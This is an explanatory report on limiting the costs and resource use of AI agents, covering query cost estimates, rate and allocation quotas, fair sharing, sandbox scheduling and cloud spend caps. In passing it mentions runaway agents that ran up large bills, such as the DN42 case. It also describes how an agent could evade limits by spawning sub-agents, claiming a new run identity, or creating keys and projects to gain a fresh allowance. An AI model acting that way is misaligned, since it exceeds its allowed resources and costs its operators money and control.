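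For most tables, BigQuery's estimate of how much data a query will read is reliable as long as nobody changes the table before the query runs. For clustered tables, which keep rows with similar values together, the estimate is only an upper bound because BigQuery can skip blocks of the table while the query runs. A query that would have read 2 gigabytes may fail under a 10-gigabyte limit because its upper bound is 12 gigabytes.

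Google Cloud warns that a `LIMIT` clause does not reduce the charge for a query on a table without clustering, because BigQuery still reads the columns in full. An agent therefore can't make such a query cheaper by asking for only ten rows. BigQuery also has a free preview that returns rows from a table, so a team that gives its agents a preview tool can save them many paid queries while they explore.

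The estimate does not cover how long a query will run or how much computing capacity it will use. *Cost Trade-offs of Reasoning and Non-Reasoning Large Language Models* (Deochake and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) reports only a weak correlation between bytes read and running time (r = 0.16) across 180 queries. One query by Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 joined four tables and used 46,620 slot-seconds, where a slot is BigQuery's unit of computing capacity. That was about 650 times the average for the model's other queries, even though Sonnet's queries read less data on average than those from four of the other five models. A byte limit therefore controls the bill well under on-demand pricing, but works poorly for customers who pay for slots or share a fixed number of them.

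### What model-written queries cost

Deochake and Mukhopadhyay gave six language models the same 30 questions about a 230-gigabyte copy of the programming site Stack Overflow, with no advice about cost. The median query read a similar amount of data for every model, between 1,190 and 1,625 megabytes. The means varied much more, from 1,789 megabytes for Opus 4.5 to 6,037 for GPT-5.1, because a few queries read far more than the rest, up to 36,640 megabytes.

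All but one of the 180 queries were correct, so testing their answers would not have revealed which queries were expensive. The most common fault was a missing date filter. For 18 of the questions, a date filter would have let BigQuery skip part of a table. GPT-5.2 always included it, while Gemini 3 Pro left it out nine times. The database cannot add a missing filter itself, because that could change the query's meaning, but a dry run would show the cost of leaving it out.

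The study concludes that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, write more efficient queries. On average, their queries read 44.5% less data than those of the other models. But the two groups' medians were close (1,313 and 1,393 megabytes), and each model answered each question only once. The paper also states that the reasoning models included date filters more often, in 89% of applicable queries compared with 67%. Its table contradicts this, since each group omitted the filter in 13 of 54 queries.

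A limit of 5 gigabytes would have stopped ten of the 180 queries, and at least nine of those ten were correct. Refusing the ten would have helped only if the models could then write cheaper queries with the same answers. The largest query cost only about 23 cents, but it would cost about $229 on a database 1,000 times the size.

A cap on each query does not limit an agent's total spending. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as data analysts for a simulated food-delivery company with 7.5 billion rows of records in BigQuery. No query could scan more than 20 GiB, which costs about 12 cents, but agents could send as many queries as they liked. Over 9,869 runs, they scanned 986 TiB at a cost of $6,160, compared with $14,502 for running the models. Most runs cost little, but in a minority the agent repeatedly sent queries that scanned close to the cap.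 Scanning in the most expensive run cost $11.36, which would take more than 90 queries even if each one reached the cap.

A token budget would not have covered much of this spending. GPT-6 Luna, one of the cheapest models, averaged 6 cents per task in tokens and 65 cents in queries. More scanning did not reliably produce better answers. Muse Spark 1.3 scanned the most data per task, and 57% of its scanning costs came from tasks on which it scored below 5 out of 100. An operator can limit the total by setting a daily BigQuery quota for each user or project, in addition to the limit on each query.

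### Counting the objects in an API response

Some APIs can also calculate a maximum cost before they run a request. GraphQL is a language in which a client lists the data it wants from an API, such as GitHub's. A request can contain lists within lists, so a short one may have an enormous response. *An Empirical Study of GraphQL Schemas* (2019) gives the example of a user's friends, their friends, and the friends of those friends. If everyone has ten friends, the response contains

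1 + 10 × (1 + 10 × (1 + 10 × 1)) = 1,111 objects.

With 100 friends each, it contains 1,010,101. In general, if a request nests K lists of up to D items each, the response can grow in proportion to Dᴷ.

Clients often have to state how many items they want from each list, for instance the first 100. Static cost analysis combines these numbers to calculate the largest possible response without looking at the data. *A Principled Approach to GraphQL Query Cost Analysis* (2020) proves that its method never underestimates the number of objects. The method needs a maximum length for every list. Requests don't always include one, so an API's owner may have to set a default or reject lists without a stated limit.

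When the study compared its method with other static analyses on GitHub data, all of them overestimated costs because real lists are often shorter than the maximum. *Learning GraphQL Query Costs (Extended Version)* (2021) describes a request for up to 100 programming languages from a code repository that uses only five, which makes the bound for that list 20 times too high. If a request nests two lists this sparse, its bound can be 400 times too high.

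The 2021 paper instead trains a model on past requests to predict the actual cost of new ones. This should reduce wrong refusals, but the prediction can be too low. An API owner who must keep every response within a size limit needs the static bound, while one who can tolerate an occasional large response may prefer the prediction.

### Worst-case bounds for joins

Databases can calculate similar bounds for joins if they know how often each value occurs in the columns that have to match. Stoian, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *How Out-of-Bounds Are Your Cardinality Estimates?*, illustrate this with two small columns that contain the same three values. In one column the values occur 1, 1 and 2 times, and in the other 1, 2 and 3 times, but the database has not recorded which count belongs to which value. The join is largest if the most frequent values coincide:

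1 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 9 rows.

It is smallest if the most frequent value in one column is the rarest in the other:

1 × 3 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 7 rows.

The true result in the example is 8. PostgreSQL's formula from the previous section also gives 4 × 6 / 3 = 8, but it provides no bound on the error.

SafeBound and LpBound, two research methods, calculate upper bounds from statistics of this kind. These bounds are never too low, but they can be much too high. In the earlier example, 500 wholesalers placed 400,000 of the shop's million orders, and PostgreSQL estimated only 10,000. If the wholesalers are the shop's 500 biggest customers, an upper bound for the orders of any 500 customers is 400,000, which is exactly right for the wholesalers. But 500 ordinary customers place only about 6,000 orders, and without more detailed statistics their bound is also 400,000, about 66 times too high. A check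 with a limit of 100,000 rows would therefore refuse both queries, even though the second is well under the limit.

Leis and colleagues suggest combining worst-case bounds with ordinary estimates to limit the largest errors. Stoian and colleagues' demonstration does this with upper bounds from LpBound and lower bounds from a newer method, xBound. When an estimate from PostgreSQL, DuckDB or Microsoft's Fabric Data Warehouse falls outside the bounds, the demonstration replaces it with the nearest bound. On queries about Stack Overflow data, this reduced Fabric's median q-error from 16.8 to 8.8, which means a typical estimate was still wrong by a factor of almost nine.

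Lower bounds matter for rare, severe underestimates. Stoian and colleagues report that when Fabric assigns processor capacity to the stages of a query, it underestimates the needs of fewer than 1% of stages. But about one stage in 10,000 needed over 70 times the capacity it received, and a few needed over 1,000 times.

A check that has both a lower and an upper bound on a query's number of rows can separate clear cases from uncertain ones. Under a limit of 100,000 rows, it can refuse a query with bounds of 150,000 and two million and allow one with bounds of 500 and 60,000. If the bounds are 500 and two million, they justify neither decision. Only one version of xBound guarantees the lower bound, since the usual version relies on compact approximations of the data. The bounds also cover only the number of rows, so a query within the limit can still run for a long time.

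### Alternatives to refusal

When a prediction is uncertain, it is often best to run the query under a strict limit. If the shop runs all 575 flagged queries with a one-minute timeout, the 80 heavy ones can use at most 80 minutes of connection time. The 495 light ones still finish if they need less than a minute, so flagging them by mistake does little harm. The 20 heavy queries that the check missed still need a timeout of their own. This approach works only if the system can stop an action partway through. It would not help with a single API call that is charged in full as soon as the agent sends it.

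The system can also answer from a sample. If 30% of the shop's million orders contain a gift card, a random sample of 10,000 orders will usually give a figure within 0.9 percentage points of that. *Query-Centric Optimization of AI Workflows via Approximate Query Processing and Proxy Models* (2026) applies sampling to queries where each row costs money because a language model has to classify it. Its method draws rows at random in stages and uses an approximate interval around the result to decide how many more it needs. Samples work well for averages and shares, but not for finding a single missing order or the largest one. The system should tell the agent that the answer is an estimate, or the agent may present it to its user as exact.

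Asking a person to approve each of the 575 flagged queries would take 19 hours at two minutes per query. Since 86% of them would be false alarms, reviewers might soon approve everything without looking. Approval is more useful with a much higher threshold, so that people see only the few queries with the largest predicted costs.

A preflight check can also prompt the agent to narrow its query, for example to one month instead of ten years. This works well during exploration, when the agent may only need to know what the data looks like. For a final answer, a narrower query may not answer the user's question, and the agent should state what it left out.

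### Telling the agent what a query will cost

Liu and colleagues propose that databases return cost estimates to agents before running their queries, especially when the cost is higher than expected. The agent could then decide whether it needs the full result. The database could also suggest, for example, querying only California instead of the whole United States, accepting a less exact answer, or combining several queries into one.

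This is a sensible idea, but their experiment did not test it, because the hints that reduced the number of queries by 18% were about the data, not cost. Deochake and Mukhopadhyay likewise left for future work the question of whether instructions such as "minimize bytes scanned" lead to cheaper queries.

A language model that rewrites a query to make it faster may break it. *Diff-SQL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models slow but working queries, along with the database's structure, its statistics and its plan for each query, and asked for faster versions. On average, 22.7% of the rewritten queries failed to run or gave different results. The share was 17% for DeepSeek-V3 and 43% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Failures were most common on complicated queries. DeepSeek-V3 broke 6% of the simple ones and 32% of the most challenging.

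Lin and colleagues reduced the damage by having the model propose a small edit instead of rewriting the whole query, then correct that edit in a second step. Across three models, this lowered the share of broken queries by about six percentage points on average and made the queries more efficient. A preflight check could similarly identify the cause of a query's high resource use, such as a missing date filter, instead of just telling the agent to use fewer resources.

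The returned plan should come from PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN` command. The related `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` has to run the query to measure its times. *E3-Rewrite* (2025), another system for rewriting queries, uses `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` only while training its model and plain `EXPLAIN` afterwards.

Whether a cheaper query saves money depends on how often it is right. Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026), in *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, calculate the expected cost of a valid answer as

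C / p

where C is the cost of one attempt and p the probability that it gives a valid result. The agent needs 1/p attempts on average if it keeps trying until it succeeds. If a query costs $10 and is right 90% of the time, a valid answer costs $11.11. If cost feedback lowers the price to $8 but breaks 22.7% of the queries that would have been right, p falls to about 70% and a valid answer costs $11.50. The rewrite has to save more than 22.7% before it pays for its own errors.

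That calculation holds only if somebody notices each wrong answer and tries again. Eizaguirre and colleagues point out that a query with a wrong filter or join may return the wrong rows without an error message. They also stopped their agent after the first query it ran, because repeated attempts on large data could become very expensive. If a query would have cost a few cents, the risk of a silent error is a good reason not to ask the agent for a cheaper version.

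## How do clouds divide shared capacity among users?

A preflight check examines one action at a time, whereas a quota covers all of a user's or project's actions together.

### Rate, amount held and work in progress

Google Cloud has three types of quota. A rate quota limits use over a period, such as 1,000 requests a day. An allocation quota limits how much a customer holds at one time, such as the number of rented machines. A concurrent quota limits how many operations run at once, and usually applies to slow ones. Some requests to create machines, for example, can run for up to an hour.

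An agent can stay within one type of quota and still use too much. By Little's law, an agent that sends ten requests a second has an average of 0.5 in progress if each takes 0.05 seconds, but 300 if each takes 30 seconds. A limit of ten concurrent requests prevents the second case, but it still lets an agent send 200 of the short requests every second, which could be expensive if the provider charges per request.

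Allocation quotas are useful for resources that agents fail to release. The price-quoting system described earlier left behind 131 megabytes of files in one task. If every task left that much, the 77th would exceed a 10-gigabyte storage quota and fail.

A request that would exceed a quota normally fails. Google Cloud has a quota adjuster that automatically requests a higher quota when a customer's use approaches the current one. This helps a growing business, but an agent stuck in a loop can trigger the same requests. Operators should probably leave the adjuster off in projects where agents run.

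### The token bucket

Many services enforce rate quotas with an algorithm called the token bucket. Its "tokens" are permits to make a request and have nothing to do with model tokens. The bucket holds up to B permits and gains r permits a second until it is full. Each request removes one, and the service refuses requests when the bucket is empty. In T seconds, a client can therefore make at most

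N = B + rT requests.

If a bucket gains 10 permits a second and holds up to 100, a client can make at most 100 + 10 × 60 = 700 requests in a minute that starts with a full bucket. If it uses them all, it can make at most 600 in the next minute. New permits are lost when the bucket is full, so a client idle for a week can't send a larger burst than one idle for ten seconds.

A simpler method counts requests and resets the count at fixed times. With a limit of 600 a minute, a client could send 600 requests just before the reset and 600 just after, for a total of 1,200 within two seconds. The token bucket would allow at most 120 in that time. Google Cloud's daily quotas reset at midnight Pacific Time, so an agent working at midnight could use two days' allowance in a few minutes.

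AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* describes the buckets for EC2, the company's service for renting machines. An account can send five launch requests at once and then two a second. But one request can launch hundreds of machines, so a separate bucket limits the number of machines. It holds 1,000 permits, one per machine, and gains two a second.

These buckets protect EC2 from sudden load but do little to protect customers from large bills. They would allow an account to launch 1,000 machines immediately and 8,200 within an hour (1,000 + 2 × 3,600). In the DN42 case, where an agent ran up a bill of more than $6,500, a limit on the launch rate might have made no difference. An allocation quota of five small machines would have limited the hourly rental cost, however quickly the agent sent its requests.

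### When requests cost different amounts

Using one permit per request works only if requests need similar resources. Suppose a light request takes 5 milliseconds of processor time and a heavy one takes five seconds. At ten requests a second, light requests use 0.05 of a processor core and heavy ones need 50 cores. If the operator can spare five cores for this client, it has to limit heavy requests to one a second. Under the same limit, a client sending only light requests could use at most 0.1% of those five cores.

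The operator can instead deduct one permit for a light request and 1,000 for a heavy one, and add 1,000 permits to the bucket each second. The client can then send 1,000 light requests or one heavy request a second, and either way it uses at most five cores on average. The bucket needs a capacity of at least 1,000 permits to admit a heavy request.

DynamoDB, Amazon's cloud database, measures reads and writes by item size. *Amazon DynamoDB* (Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) defines one read unit as one read a second of an item of up to 4 kilobytes, and one write unit as one write a second of an item of up to 1 kilobyte. EC2, Amazon's virtual machine service, uses a cruder method. A request to list all of an account's machines, without a filter or a page size, draws on a token bucket with half the usual size and refill rate.

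A request's size does not always show how much work it causes. Airbnb used to count queries per second in its key-value store, a database that looks up items by name. It now assigns each query a number of request units, using an approximate formula that distinguishes between similar-looking operations that put very different loads on the database. Google's engineers also found queries per second a poor measure of capacity, according to a copy of their chapter on overload posted on Coggle. A rate for converting queries into resources can become wrong as the software or its use changes, so they recommend measuring capacity directly in resources, usually processor time.

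The server may not know how many permits a complicated database query will use until the query ends. It can deduct a few permits at the start and the rest afterwards, letting the balance fall below zero. If a query uses 30,000 permits and the bucket gains 1,000 a second, the client then has to wait about 30 seconds before it can send another. However, an agent can start 80 such queries before the first one ends, so the server still needs a quota on concurrent queries.

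### Fairness across several resources

Fixed quotas can leave capacity idle while someone is waiting for it. Max-min fairness avoids this by giving each user an equal share and dividing whatever one user doesn't need among the others. If three users share a processor and one needs only 20% of it, the other two get 40% each.

An equal share is harder to define when one user mainly needs processors and another mainly needs memory. In *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) proposed comparing users by their dominant share. A user's dominant resource is the one they hold the largest fraction of, and that fraction is their dominant share. The scheduler always gives the next task to the user with the smallest dominant share.

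In their standard example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, which is 11% of the processors and 22% of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, or 33% of the processors and 6% of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors. The scheduler assigns five tasks:

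| Task goes to | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | Processors in use | Memory in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 0% | 1 | 4 GB |
| B | 22% | 33% | 4 | 5 GB |
| A | 44% | 33% | 5 | 9 GB |
| B | 44% | 67% | 8 | 10 GB |
| A | 67% | 67% | 9 | 14 GB |

User A gets three tasks and user B gets two. If each user instead had a separate cluster with half of each resource, A could run only two whole tasks and B only one.

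Users also can't gain by exaggerating what their tasks need. If B claims 2 gigabytes per task instead of 1, A still runs three tasks and B two. Ghodsi and colleagues compare this with a market in which each user starts with an equal part of every resource and trades, where the same lie would raise B's share of the processors from 55% to 60%. They also mention a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80% of the time, and some users ran useless loops to qualify.

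Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance*, argue instead for proportional fairness, which researchers had long used for sharing network connections. For a fixed set of users, it maximises the product of their task counts. In the example, if users can run fractions of tasks, A gets about 4.1 and B about 1.6. This uses all the processors and memory, whereas dominant resource fairness leaves 4 gigabytes idle. Bonald and Roberts found that protection against exaggerated demands matters little when jobs come and go at random. An agent's jobs may not fit that model well, because sub-agents often start together.

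### From fixed limits to global admission control

Amazon has changed how DynamoDB enforces its limits several times since launching the service in 2012. DynamoDB splits each table into partitions, which it stores on different machines. At first, customers bought throughput for a table, and DynamoDB divided it equally among the table's partitions. Each machine could enforce the limits of its own partitions without communicating with the others.

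Elhemali and colleagues give the example of a table with 3,200 write units divided equally among four partitions, so that each has 800. Suppose agents write 1,000 small items a second, all to the partition that holds today's orders. DynamoDB would refuse 200 of those writes each second, even though the customer had paid for 3,200. When a partition grew too large, DynamoDB split it and gave each half 400 units, which could make the problem worse. Many customers responded by buying more capacity than they needed.

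Amazon first let DynamoDB partitions save unused capacity for up to five minutes and use it in a burst if their machine had spare capacity. Each partition had one token bucket for its normal allowance and one for bursts, and the machine had its own bucket. To handle longer peaks, DynamoDB later raised the limits of busy partitions if the table as a whole was within its limit. This eliminated more than 99.99% of the refusals caused by uneven use, but it started only after DynamoDB had refused some requests.

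Global admission control replaced that second mechanism. A central service now tracks how much of its total allowance each table has used. The servers that receive requests keep small local buckets of permits and get more from the central service every few seconds, so they can make quick decisions without checking each request centrally. A busy partition can also use capacity that the others don't need. DynamoDB still caps individual partitions so that one application can't take over a machine.

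The same design would suit 20 sub-agents running on different machines. Each could take a few permits at a time from a shared allowance and use them to send requests. A fixed division would leave some sub-agents waiting while others had permits they didn't need.

DynamoDB also offers on-demand tables, for which customers don't have to choose a throughput. Such a table immediately accepts up to twice its previous peak traffic, and DynamoDB adds capacity if traffic keeps growing. DynamoDB would therefore refuse few requests from an agent stuck in a loop, and the customer would pay for the extra requests.

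### Limits on one machine

On a Linux machine, an operator can limit programs' resource use with control groups, the operating-system feature mentioned earlier. The groups form a tree, and a limit on one group covers all the groups below it. Each group can have a soft and a hard memory limit. If the group's programs exceed the soft limit, Linux slows them down and tries to reclaim memory. If they exceed the hard limit and Linux can't reclaim enough, it kills one or more of them.

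A fixed memory limit works poorly for coding agents. Zheng and colleagues measured 144 tasks that Claude Code performed with two models. On average, the agents used only 8–13% of one processor core. They needed about 185 megabytes of memory while idle, but some tool calls raised this to between 2 and 4 gigabytes for a second or two. If the operator reserves peak memory for every agent, a machine with 128 gigabytes can hold only 32 to 64 agents, and more than 90% of the memory is usually unused. If the limit is close to the average, Linux may kill an agent during a normal test run.

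Zheng and colleagues built AgentCgroup, which gives each tool call its own control group inside the agent's group. Before a call, an agent can state whether it expects to need a lot of memory. When memory runs short, AgentCgroup slows or pauses less important work instead of killing it. In a small test, the researchers replayed the memory use of three recorded sessions, which together needed about 1,233 megabytes, under a limit of 1,100 megabytes. Linux killed one of the sessions when AgentCgroup was not used, but all three finished when it was, and the most important one took 2.8% longer.

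*TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested a different method, which delays tool calls until the machine has enough free capacity. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running its tools. The researchers first tried reserving each sandbox's full allocation, which kept average processor use at 23% for six hours on a set of scientific tasks. They also tried accepting new sandboxes whenever less than 80% of the machine was in use. That filled the machine within an hour, but processor use then stayed at 100% for another hour and tool calls slowed down.

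Slow tool calls can also give agents wrong information. For example, an agent trying to speed up a program may blame its latest change for a delay that other agents caused. When Li and colleagues re-scored identical solutions on the overcrowded machine, the scores changed by an average of 77%.

TideSand predicts how many cores a tool call will need from the sandbox's last three demanding calls. It releases the new call only if

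U + P + r ≤ 0.7C

where U is the number of cores in use, P the cores that recently released calls have reserved but not yet used, r the reservation for the new call, and C the total number of cores. Suppose a machine has 56 cores, so the limit is 39.2. If 20 are in use, 6 are pending and a new call needs 8, the total is 34 and the call can start. A second call that also needs 8 would bring the total to 42, so it has to wait. Without P, TideSand might release both calls before the first showed up in the measurements.

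To the agent, the wait looks like a slow answer from the model. TideSand applies a similar test to memory traffic and can move waiting agents' memory to disk. It completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as full reservation, and the calls themselves took about as long to run. These results come from replaying recorded sessions on one type of machine, so they don't show how agents would change their behaviour in response to the waits.

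Zheng and colleagues argued that past use is a poor guide to an agent's needs because runs of the same task can differ widely. TideSand allows for this by reserving a sandbox's full processor limit when it predicts that a call will need at least half of that limit. It also saves the state of some sandboxes before risky calls, so that it can stop those calls if the machine becomes overloaded and run them again later. TideSand stopped and reran fewer than 0.5% of calls.

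Sandbox capacity can be a large part of an agent's cost. Li and colleagues ran three OpenAI models on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Processors and memory together accounted for 16% of the total cost with one model, 34% with another and 74% with GPT-6 Luna.

### Limits on a cluster

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on a cluster of machines, restricts resource use at two levels. Each container can have a request, which is the capacity Kubernetes sets aside for it, and a limit, which the machine enforces with control groups. A resource quota caps the total of these requests or limits for a namespace, a named part of the cluster that often belongs to one team. The quota can also cap the number of objects created there.

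Kubernetes checks the quota when a program tries to create something new, and refuses if the total would exceed it. The total counts what containers request, not what they use. Suppose a namespace has a memory quota of 64 gigabytes. If each agent requests 4 gigabytes to cover its peaks, the quota allows 16 agents, even if together they use only a few gigabytes. If each requests half a gigabyte and has a higher limit, the quota allows 128, but they could run short of memory if many peak at once.

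Kubernetes quotas can keep one team's agents from taking the whole cluster, but a quota on resource requests doesn't schedule the agents' individual tool calls. An operator could use quotas to divide the cluster among teams and a system like TideSand to share each machine among a team's agents.

### Who the quota applies to

A quota also needs a subject, meaning the person or program whose use the system adds up. For an agent, there are four main choices:

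| Subject | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| API key | A service can check it easily | One person may have several keys, and several programs may share one |
| Person | Covers every agent the person uses | An agent can use up the allowance its owner needs |
| Agent | Keeps its use separate from people and other programs | One faulty run can block the agent's other runs |
| Run | Contains a single faulty task | A person can start many runs, and the service has to know which run sent each request |

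EC2 counts requests by account and Region (one of AWS's geographical areas). AWS's *Troubleshooting API request errors* explains that a user's requests count towards the total for that user's account. If the shop and its agent share an account, the agent could use up the launch requests that the shop needs to add machines during a sale. The account has a separate allowance in each Region, so an agent allowed to work in ten Regions has ten times the allowance of an agent limited to one.

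Google Cloud applies most quotas to a project, and all the applications in a project share them. An operator can stop agents from using up the quota its other applications need by giving the agents their own project. But each project has separate quotas, so two agent projects may have twice the allowance of one. Some Google Cloud quotas avoid this by applying to a folder or a whole organisation and counting the use of every project inside it.

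Sub-agents can multiply an allowance in the same way. Suppose the shop's database allows ten connections per agent. If an agent starts 20 sub-agents with separate identities, the 21 agents together are allowed 210 connections, more than twice what the database has. If each sub-agent starts another 20, there are 421 agents with a combined allowance of 4,210 connections.

Dominant resource fairness has the same weakness, even though users can't gain by exaggerating their needs. In the example with 9 processors, suppose user A registers as two users. The scheduler gives each of A's identities one task and then gives B one. B's dominant share is now higher than theirs, so each of A's identities gets a second task. That leaves 2 processors and 1 gigabyte, too little for another task of either kind. A ends up with four tasks instead of three, and B with one instead of two.

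A hierarchical quota prevents this by counting each request at every level. A sub-agent's connection counts towards the quotas of the sub-agent, its run and its owner, and the database accepts it only if all three have room. If the run is limited to ten connections and each sub-agent to three, three sub-agents could use nine connections and a fourth could use the last one. The run could never have more than ten, no matter how many sub-agents it started.

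Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a system for running agents in which a child process cannot have looser limits than its parent. That rule alone does not limit the children's combined use, since 20 children that each have the parent's limit of ten connections could use 200 in total. The system also has to count the children's use toward the parent's total, and Zhang's design includes hierarchical accounting to do this.

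An operator could instead divide the parent's allowance among its sub-agents in advance. This needs no shared count, but 10 connections are too few to give one to each of 20 sub-agents, and sub-agents that finish early leave their share unused. A shared count uses the capacity better but requires every request to carry the run's identity. A gateway outside the agent's control should add that identity, because an agent that chose its own could claim to be a new run whenever it reached a limit.

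AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* similarly recommends enforcing limits outside the agent's loop, with separate spending limits for each cycle of the loop, each task and each day. A task limit stops a faulty run early, and a daily limit also caps total spending when someone starts hundreds of normal runs.

An agent with permission to create API keys, cloud projects or Kubernetes namespaces may be able to give itself a new allowance, so an operator should withhold those permissions unless a higher-level quota covers everything the agent creates.

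## How can a spending limit hold when charges arrive late and sub-agents act at once?

Quotas restrict how fast an agent can use a resource or how much it can hold, but even a slow agent can spend a lot in a month. A budget limits total spending. Enforcing it requires an up-to-date total of what the agent has spent, and cloud billing data often arrives hours late. A program that prices each action itself can keep a more current total, but sub-agents that check it at the same moment can still exceed the budget together.

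### Late billing data

A cloud provider collects usage records from many machines, applies the customer's prices and discounts, and adds the charges to the account. Actual costs usually appear in billing reports within a day but sometimes take longer, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*.

If an agent spends s dollars an hour and its limit relies on data that is D hours old, the agent can exceed the limit by about

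overshoot = s × D.

Here is what different delays would mean at the spending rates of the two incidents described earlier:

| Delay | DN42 agent ($270 an hour) | Accounting agent ($50,000 an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $22.50 | about $4,200 |
| 1 hour | $270 | $50,000 |
| 24 hours | $6,480 | $1,200,000 |

The DN42 agent ran for only 24 hours, so a cap based on day-old billing data would have saved its operator almost nothing. When billing is slow, an operator can instead limit how fast the agent spends. If quotas hold an agent to $5 an hour, it can spend at most $120 during a 24-hour billing delay.

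A budget alert only sends a message, so the time a person takes to react adds to the delay. If the DN42 operator had received an email at midnight and read it at eight in the morning, the agent would have spent another $2,160 in between. The consultancy Convective's December 2026 guide, *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, advises treating AWS Budgets as "a smoke alarm, not a cap".

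Google Cloud describes enterprises that built their own spending caps using destructive actions, such as detaching the account's means of payment. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* explains two less drastic ways to cap each person's use of Bedrock, AWS's service for calling AI models. One reads exact billing records, which are about an hour old, and costs about $3.50 a month. The other reads the log of model calls in near real time and costs about $15.50 a month. The extra $12 a month is well worth paying for an agent that spends $270 an hour.

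### Caps from Google Cloud and AWS

In July 2026, Google Cloud introduced spend caps, which pause a service when a project reaches its monthly budget. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, promises that caps on AI services take effect "within minutes". The caps act this quickly because they use estimated costs instead of waiting for actual costs. The estimates use list prices and ignore discounts, so a customer with a 30% discount and a $1,000 cap would lose access after spending about $700.

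Google charges for anything a customer uses before the cap takes effect, and recommends setting the cap slightly below the true limit. The gap should cover what the agent can spend during the delay. If the agent can spend $270 an hour and the cap takes effect ten minutes late, the agent can spend another $45 in that time, so a customer who can't afford more than $500 should set the cap at $455 or less.

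AWS followed in September with spend limits for whole projects. The two products work quite differently:

| | Google Cloud spend caps | AWS spend limits |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit covers | One service in one project | Everything in one project |
| What stops | New requests to that service | All of the project's resources |
| How soon | Within minutes for AI services | AWS gives no figure |
| How use resumes | Automatically the next month, or when someone lifts the cap | When the customer raises the limit |
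| Who can have one | Direct customers, but not those who buy through resellers | So far, a limited number of customers on paid plans |

Google's spend caps were generally available by November 2026, but InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) lists only four services they cover. The Gemini API and the Agent Platform provide AI models and tools for building agents, while Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions run customers' code. Rented virtual machines are not on the list, so a spend cap would not have stopped the DN42 agent if it had rented its machines from Google. BigQuery is not on it either, so its customers still need the daily quotas described earlier.

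Because each cap covers only one service in one project, the budgets also add up. A project that uses all four services with a $500 cap on each can spend $2,000 a month, and ten such projects can spend $20,000. Google does not offer a spend cap for a folder or a whole organisation.

Once someone lifts one of Google's caps by hand, it will not act again that month unless the customer raises its amount. If an administrator lifts a cap to restore a service without noticing the agent that caused the problem, that agent can resume spending with no cap to stop it. If nobody lifts the cap, the service resumes on the first of the next month, and a faulty agent that is still running can start spending again. When Google launched the caps in July, they stayed in force until someone lifted them. Changing or lifting a cap requires a specific permission, which an operator should not give to an agent.

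The AWS limit would cover rented machines, because AWS stops everything in the project. Customers can also choose controls that act earlier. AWS can stop new resources from starting about seven days before it expects a project to reach its limit, pause idle resources at about five days, and pause the most expensive ones at about four days. These controls suit spending that grows gradually. A runaway agent may take a project from normal spending to its limit within hours, too quickly for them to help.

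Some of these actions are hard to reverse. If the most expensive resource is reserved capacity for a Bedrock model, AWS deletes the reservation and the weights of any model the customer has fine-tuned, so the customer has to train the model again. After a project reaches its limit, AWS keeps the project's data for 90 days and then permanently deletes it unless the customer acts.

### Should hard caps be the default?

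In *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, argues that every service with usage-based prices should have a hard cap by default. Customers could remove the cap by ticking a clearly worded box accepting responsibility for the charges. An email sent at midnight does not help someone who is asleep while a faulty service spends thousands of dollars. Willison also points out that coding agents make it much easier to start programs that cost money, including for people who have never managed a cloud account.

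The main objection to a hard cap is that it takes a working service offline. A business may not want its website to return errors just because it has had an unusually good month. Willison expects most businesses and individuals would still "prefer errors to a surprise $10,000+ bill".

That is probably true of hobby projects and small companies, but Willison offers no evidence about larger ones. If the online shop takes $5,000 an hour, a cap that stops its checkout for an hour loses $5,000 in sales to save $300. Attackers can also take a capped service offline by sending it enough billable requests to use up the budget.

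However, a default doesn't have to suit everyone. A company that forgets to remove a cap finds out when its service stops, usually after several warnings, while a person who forgets to add one may find out from the bill. The shop could also put its agents in a separate project with a hard cap and set only alerts on the checkout's project. AWS designed its spend limits mainly for experiments and learning, and recommends them for live services only if a brief pause is acceptable.

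Willison most wanted such caps from AWS. AWS had announced its spend limits on September 16 but was still releasing them gradually when he wrote on October 3. In December, Convective was still telling customers that AWS had no hard limit.

### Pricing each model call at a gateway

An organisation can total its spending sooner by sending all its model requests through a gateway. The gateway can calculate each call's cost from the token count in the model's reply, without waiting for the provider's billing system.

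Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that applies a spending limit to each developer in an organisation. Before each request, the gateway looks up how much the developer has spent in the current day, week and month. After the reply, it adds the cost. If the total is now over the cap, it refuses the developer's next request. The limit therefore covers all the agents one developer runs, but it is not shared across the organisation, so a default of $500 a month for each of 200 developers allows $100,000 in total.

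If a program cancels an answer before the token count arrives, Anthropic's gateway charges about one token for every four characters it has already passed on. It also applies a standard price to models it does not recognise. Both are estimates, but they stop an agent from evading the cap by cancelling requests early.

The gateway keeps its totals in a database. If the database does not respond within two seconds, the gateway lets the request through by default, but an administrator can set it to refuse the request instead. The default keeps developers working during an outage, but agents can then spend without limit. Refusing is probably better for an agent running unattended overnight.

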